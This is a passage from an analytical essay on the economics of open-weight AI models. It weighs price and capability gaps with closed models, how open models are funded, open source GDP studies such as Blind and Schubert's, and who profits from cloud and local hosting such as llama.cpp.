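Token counts exaggerate the importance of cheap models, which firms use for large amounts of simple work. Giveaways can also inflate token counts, as Dataconomy reported of the open model MiniMax M2.5. Spending understates the importance of cheap models, because the same work done for a sixth of the price counts for only a sixth as much. The rise in spending in July is still good evidence of progress. Vercel attributes nearly all of it to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. These cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, so customers were choosing them for more than their low price.

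The best open models' price advantage over their closed rivals has shrunk since 2025, when the discount averaged 87%. In July, Tunguz (2026) found that the median advanced open model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less. DeepSeek raised its prices in August. By September, according to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a broad index of tests and cost 40% less, about half the average discount of 2025.

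Mozilla estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones in capability. The best closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could, measured by the length of task a model completes half the time. The gap was wider when models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. Open models led in building websites. A firm that needs a website could therefore save money with an open model and lose nothing, while a law firm searching thousands of pages of evidence might have good reason to pay more for a closed one.

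### Who pays for the next open model

Every heavily used model in the 2025 OpenRouter data, open or closed, came from a company. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, treat this as a basic difference from open source software, which grew out of a movement that valued sharing for its own sake. They describe Meta's release of Llama as a way to make its design the industry standard, recruit researchers and undercut rivals such as OpenAI that charge for access. The contrast in motives is easy to overstate, because nearly half of the open source contributors in a 2020 survey they cite were paid for their work. Cost is a more important difference. A company can support an open source project by paying one engineer, but training a leading model costs far more than that.

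Competition between hosts makes it harder for a developer to recover the cost of training an open model. If a developer spends $100 million on training and earns five cents per million tokens after running costs, it must sell two quadrillion tokens to break even. Vercel's gateway carries tens of trillions of tokens a month for all models combined. If the developer raises its price, customers can move to another host that runs the same weights and paid nothing to train them.

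Jamison and Yu examined why companies release model weights. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, scored each for openness, and measured demand by the number of developers building on each one. They estimated that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs. In their account, companies accept the loss because a larger community of users will help them build a better and more profitable successor.

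The study has no data on any company's actual costs or profits from openness. Its model assumes that each company chose the most profitable degree of openness, and it infers the costs from that choice. If the short-term benefits look too small to justify the choice, the model attributes the rest to future benefits, even if the true reason was a government subsidy, prestige or a mistake. The result shows that long-term strategy could explain the releases, but it is weak evidence that strategy was the actual reason.

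A more worrying result for users is that openness attracts fewer extra developers as models improve. In Jamison and Yu's estimates, the effect of openness on adoption is

6.453 − 14.923 × quality

The effect is strongly positive for the median model, which has a quality of 0.17. It falls to zero at a quality of 0.43 and is negative for the best models in the data, perhaps because few developers can run such large models themselves. A company with a leading model also gives up more revenue by releasing it. These companies may therefore have the least reason to release their models, even though they are best able to advance open AI.

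Outside money has probably helped developers of open models so far. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suspects that Chinese developers benefit from state support, though outsiders can't tell how much. Artzi also says that if the accusations of distillation are true, closed developers have in effect paid part of the Chinese developers' costs. Interconnects expects distillation to become harder, because the newest models get much of their skill from training environments that their developers can keep hidden.

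Interconnects makes the more hopeful forecast that the open model business as a whole will capture more value than the closed laboratories, spread over many companies. But this will fund new open models only if enough of the money reaches the companies that pay for training. Tan and colleagues want governments to help by paying to run and fine-tune open models as well as to train them.

If companies stopped releasing new open models, users would keep the weights they already had. But a four-month lag behind closed models would grow to sixteen months after a year if closed models kept improving at the same pace. Abandoned software also falls behind, but any competent programmer can continue developing it, whereas continuing to develop an abandoned model requires paying for another training run.

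## Who receives the gains

The second premise in the argument for open-weight AI is that openness spread the value of open source software widely. The signatories of the July 2026 letter expect open models to spread gains in the same way. "Widely" can mean that many people use something, that they all gain a good deal from it, or that the profit doesn't end up with a small group.

Suppose 10,000 bakeries and one large online shop use the same free database. Each bakery saves $500 a year and the shop saves $20 million. Nearly all the users are small businesses, but the shop gets 80% of the savings. Who keeps the money then depends on competition. Bakeries with many rivals will probably cut their prices, so their $5 million goes to their customers. A shop with few rivals can keep its $20 million for its owners.

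The $8.8 trillion estimate of open source software's value is a total across firms. It counts gains the same way whichever firm receives them, and it doesn't show how they are divided among owners, workers, customers or countries. None of the total is a payment to the 5% of developers who wrote nearly all of the valuable code.

### Large and small countries

In *Estimating the GDP effect of Open Source Software and its complementarities*, Blind and Schubert (2023) compared 32 countries from 2000 to 2018. They measured open source activity by commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to projects on GitHub. They then estimated how each country's GDP moved with its commits, allowing for capital, employment, research spending, patents and payments for foreign technology.

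When the rest of the world made 1% more commits, a country's GDP was 0.049% higher in the long run. When its own programmers made 1% more, its GDP was 0.027% lower. Blind and Schubert's explanation is that a country bears the cost of its programmers' work while foreign competitors use the result for nothing. To estimate the loss if nobody contributed, they scaled both effects up to a 100% fall in commits:

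4.9% − 2.7% = 2.2%

The 2.2% of GDP that Hugging Face cited comes from this scaling, which the formula does not support. The formula relates percentage changes in commits to percentage changes in GDP, so a 90% fall in all commits would cost about 5% of GDP, a 99% fall would cost about 10%, and a complete end to commits would reduce GDP to zero. The estimate is usable for small changes, such as a loss of 0.022% of GDP from 1% fewer commits, but not for a world without open source.

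The estimated gain also depends on which countries are included. Among the 25 EU members in the data, the net gain was only 0.8%. Yet Blind and Schubert used the 2.2% figure to put the EU's gain at about $400 billion a year in CIRCLE's *Open Source Software-policy can influence the global economy* (2023), a policy brief for Lund University. Their own EU estimate of 0.8% would give about $145 billion.

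Both economists also worked on the study behind the European Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021), which is the source of the €65 billion to €95 billion that Hugging Face cited. The study estimated that EU companies had invested about €1 billion in open source software in 2018, and predicted that 10% more contributions would add 0.4% to 0.6% to GDP. Blind and Schubert's later figures imply a gain of about 0.2% if every country contributes 10% more, and a small loss for a typical country that does so alone.

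According to FOSSlife, the Commission's study found that the benefits came mainly from openness and labour savings rather than extra revenue. Labour savings go first to employers, who need fewer hours of programming for the same product. A total for the whole economy doesn't show how much of those savings employers passed on in lower prices, or whether programmers earned less as a result.

Blind and Schubert did not measure inequality between countries. Their data include no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so they can't show whether open source narrows the gap between rich and poor ones. They did find that size matters. In one check on their results, they let both effects vary with the number of workers in a country. Their estimates imply these changes in GDP:

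| Workers in the country | 1% more commits from abroad | 1% more commits from home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | +0.028% | −0.032% |
| 10 million | +0.010% | −0.007% |
| 100 million | −0.008% | +0.017% |

Free code from abroad helps small countries most, but they also lose most when they give their own code away, because more of the firms that benefit are foreign. These estimates are rough. They suggest that free foreign code harms large economies, which is hard to explain and conflicts with the main results, in which every country gains from it. They also come from a simpler method, which can show a connection between two trends just because both are rising. If the pattern is right, though, a small country does best by using open source and contributing little, which would leave the cost of writing it to others.

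### Skilled firms and rich places

A firm that installs free software does not automatically gain from it. Frank Nagle's *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity* (2018) found productivity gains for firms that already had complementary technical skills. Cerquera and Müller's *Open Source, ICT Infrastructure and Firm Performance* (2009) found no gain in output per worker among German firms that adopted open source server systems or applications. Firms that put open source operating systems on employees' PCs became less productive, which Cerquera and Müller attribute to the cost of introducing them. Desktop software has changed a lot since 2009, but firms still need staff who can install and maintain it.

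Start-ups show a similar pattern. Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023), in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, found that when a country's programmers participated more in GitHub, more technology companies started there the next year. In a 2020 version by Nagle and Greenstein, 1% more commits led to between 0.1% and 0.5% more new technology companies and almost 1% more investment in start-ups. Even if the percentage increase were the same in every country, the gap in the number of new companies would widen. An increase of 0.3% means 30 more companies in a country that founds 10,000 a year, and less than one in a country that founds 100.

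Wright and her co-authors concluded that open source adds to a country's existing advantages rather than replacing them. Wright's (2023) dissertation, *Entrepreneurial Strategy and Scaling in a Global Digital Economy*, reports that open source platforms increase the founding of companies overall, but more so in places that are already well endowed. Many places gain, but those that were already ahead gain more, probably in percentage terms as well.

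None of these studies measures how much ordinary people gain. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, argues that the free software movement set out to give freedom to computer users and ended up giving it to developers. People who can't program have little use for source code. They benefit from free browsers and cheaper websites, but GDP captures little of that benefit. Open models could spread gains more evenly than open source software did, because someone who can't program can ask a model for help in plain language, though a closed model can give the same help to anyone who can afford it.

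### The Commerce Department's warning

NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, published its report on open-weight models in July 2024. The chapter *Competition, Innovation, and Research* cites the Harvard study for the statement that sharing software has "added trillions to the global economy". This misreads the study, which did not measure any addition to output. The statement appears in a passage about the risks of open weights. NTIA immediately adds that some people argue that open source increases global inequality, and cites Blind and Schubert, whose closest finding is that small countries lose from their own contributions.

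NTIA warns that open weights could make a market look more competitive than it is. Hundreds of companies may sell products built on open models while a few control most of the computing power and skilled staff. NTIA points out that a small number of companies came to dominate the technology industry while open source was popular, and it describes how a company could use an open model to become dominant too. Releasing the model early could lead others to adopt the company's technology, leave competitors with fewer customers, and let outsiders improve the company's internal systems for free. The company could later charge for licences. As an example, NTIA cites a report that Meta would make the largest cloud companies pay for Llama 2.

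NTIA expects firms that build applications to benefit more. A start-up can make a customer service tool or a legal search engine without paying to train a model, and without worrying that a closed developer will cut off its access if the two become competitors. NTIA adds that open models could serve communities that large companies ignore because serving them earns too little money.

NTIA expected open weights to have little effect on the market for the most advanced models, because training them costs so much. Meta alone planned to spend over $7 billion on chips in 2024, while the planned American research resource for academics was to get $2.6 billion over six years. The forecast was too pessimistic about competition, since by 2026 several Chinese companies were releasing models only months behind the best closed ones. But these companies are well funded, so NTIA was right that academics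 and small firms would not catch up.

### Who profits in the cloud

In the 2024 *Nature* paper *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West go further than NTIA. They argue that even the most open model gives outsiders little power while a few companies control the computers needed to train and run it. Anyone may download the weights, but a firm that wants to serve many customers usually has to rent computers, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which can then profit from a model they didn't build. To compete with them, a newcomer would need its own data, chips and customers as well as the weights. In a 2023 paper that NTIA quotes, Widder, West and Whittaker wrote that technology companies first fought open source, then embraced it because it let them set standards while others worked for free.

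Microsoft offered Llama 2 even though it competed with the models of OpenAI, Microsoft's partner. When a reporter asked why, a spokesperson answered that a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the go-to cloud platform for AI, according to NTIA's account.

A cloud company can profit from hosting an open model while its customers gain far more. Suppose a firm stops paying $120,000 a year for a closed model and pays a cloud company $20,000 to run an open one that is just as good. Even if half of that payment is profit, the cloud company gains $10,000 and the firm saves $100,000. Competition between hosts helps keep prices low. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could save $24.8 billion by switching from closed models to open ones. If they did, most of that money would pass from closed developers to customers.

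Because the firm can keep the weights, it can also move them to another host or buy its own machines, as NTIA notes. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of Reflection, an AI company that signed the July letter, compares this to owning instead of renting. He cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of AI models through APIs, and he argues that open weights let hospitals, factories and small businesses avoid depending on them. The estimate is a good reason to want more competition, but it dates from 2025, after several years of open releases, which suggests that open weights had not yet produced much competition among large customers.

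Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that a company building a product on an AI model learns its strengths and faults, and that much of this knowledge may be useless with another model. Switching can therefore cost the company more than the move itself. In their mathematical model, a developer may charge little at first to let its customer build up this experience, then earn more once switching has become expensive. If a law required full openness, competitors' models would become easier to adopt, so the developer might give up on keeping the customer and charge a high fee from the start. This can leave customers worse off overall. A subsidy for using AI can also fail, because in some cases the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy.

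These results depend on the developer being able to charge for its model however open it is. This condition holds for a company selling a partly open service, but not for freely licensed weights that many rival hosts offer. Xu and colleagues also find that the harm from required openness can disappear when customers can take their experience to another model.

The best evidence that small firms benefit is a Linux Foundation survey, commissioned by Meta, which found that smaller businesses adopted open source AI at a higher rate than larger ones. According to Meta, nearly half of the organisations gave cost savings as a major reason for choosing it. The survey supports the claim that use is broad, but adoption rates don't measure how much each group gains. For example, if 60% of 1,000 small firms save $5,000 each and 40% of 20 large firms save $1 million each, the small firms save $3 million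 in total and the large ones save $8 million.

### Who profits when models run locally

A firm can avoid cloud companies by running models on its own computers. The free program llama.cpp makes this practical. It can use compressed weights, so a model with 7 billion parameters fits in an ordinary computer's memory, and the user pays no fee per token. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines llama.cpp to find out whether control has merely moved from cloud companies to somebody else.

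Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes at first and about 30% by 2026, as companies and the project's core team took over. The companies that release models did little to make them run, and in more than half of the model families compared, the owner contributed nothing. Chip makers did much more, since each wants its own hardware to run models well. By 2026 Nvidia was making about half of the changes to Vulkan, the part of the program meant for graphics chips of any brand, and one of its additions works only on Nvidia chips.

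In February 2026 Hugging Face hired the core team. The program is still free for anyone to copy and change, but Hugging Face sells services around its model-sharing site. Lee and colleagues worry that the company will decide which models are easy to find, convert and run.

The data show who did the work but not who made money from it, so the claim about profits is partly inferred from the companies' business models. The free licence also limits what Hugging Face can do, because unhappy users could continue developing the program without the company. Chip makers face wider competition here than in data centres, where Nvidia takes 80% to 90% of the revenue from AI chips. Versions for Nvidia's own software made up 24% of the llama.cpp downloads labelled by hardware, and versions for Apple, Huawei, AMD and Intel chips together made up about the same share.
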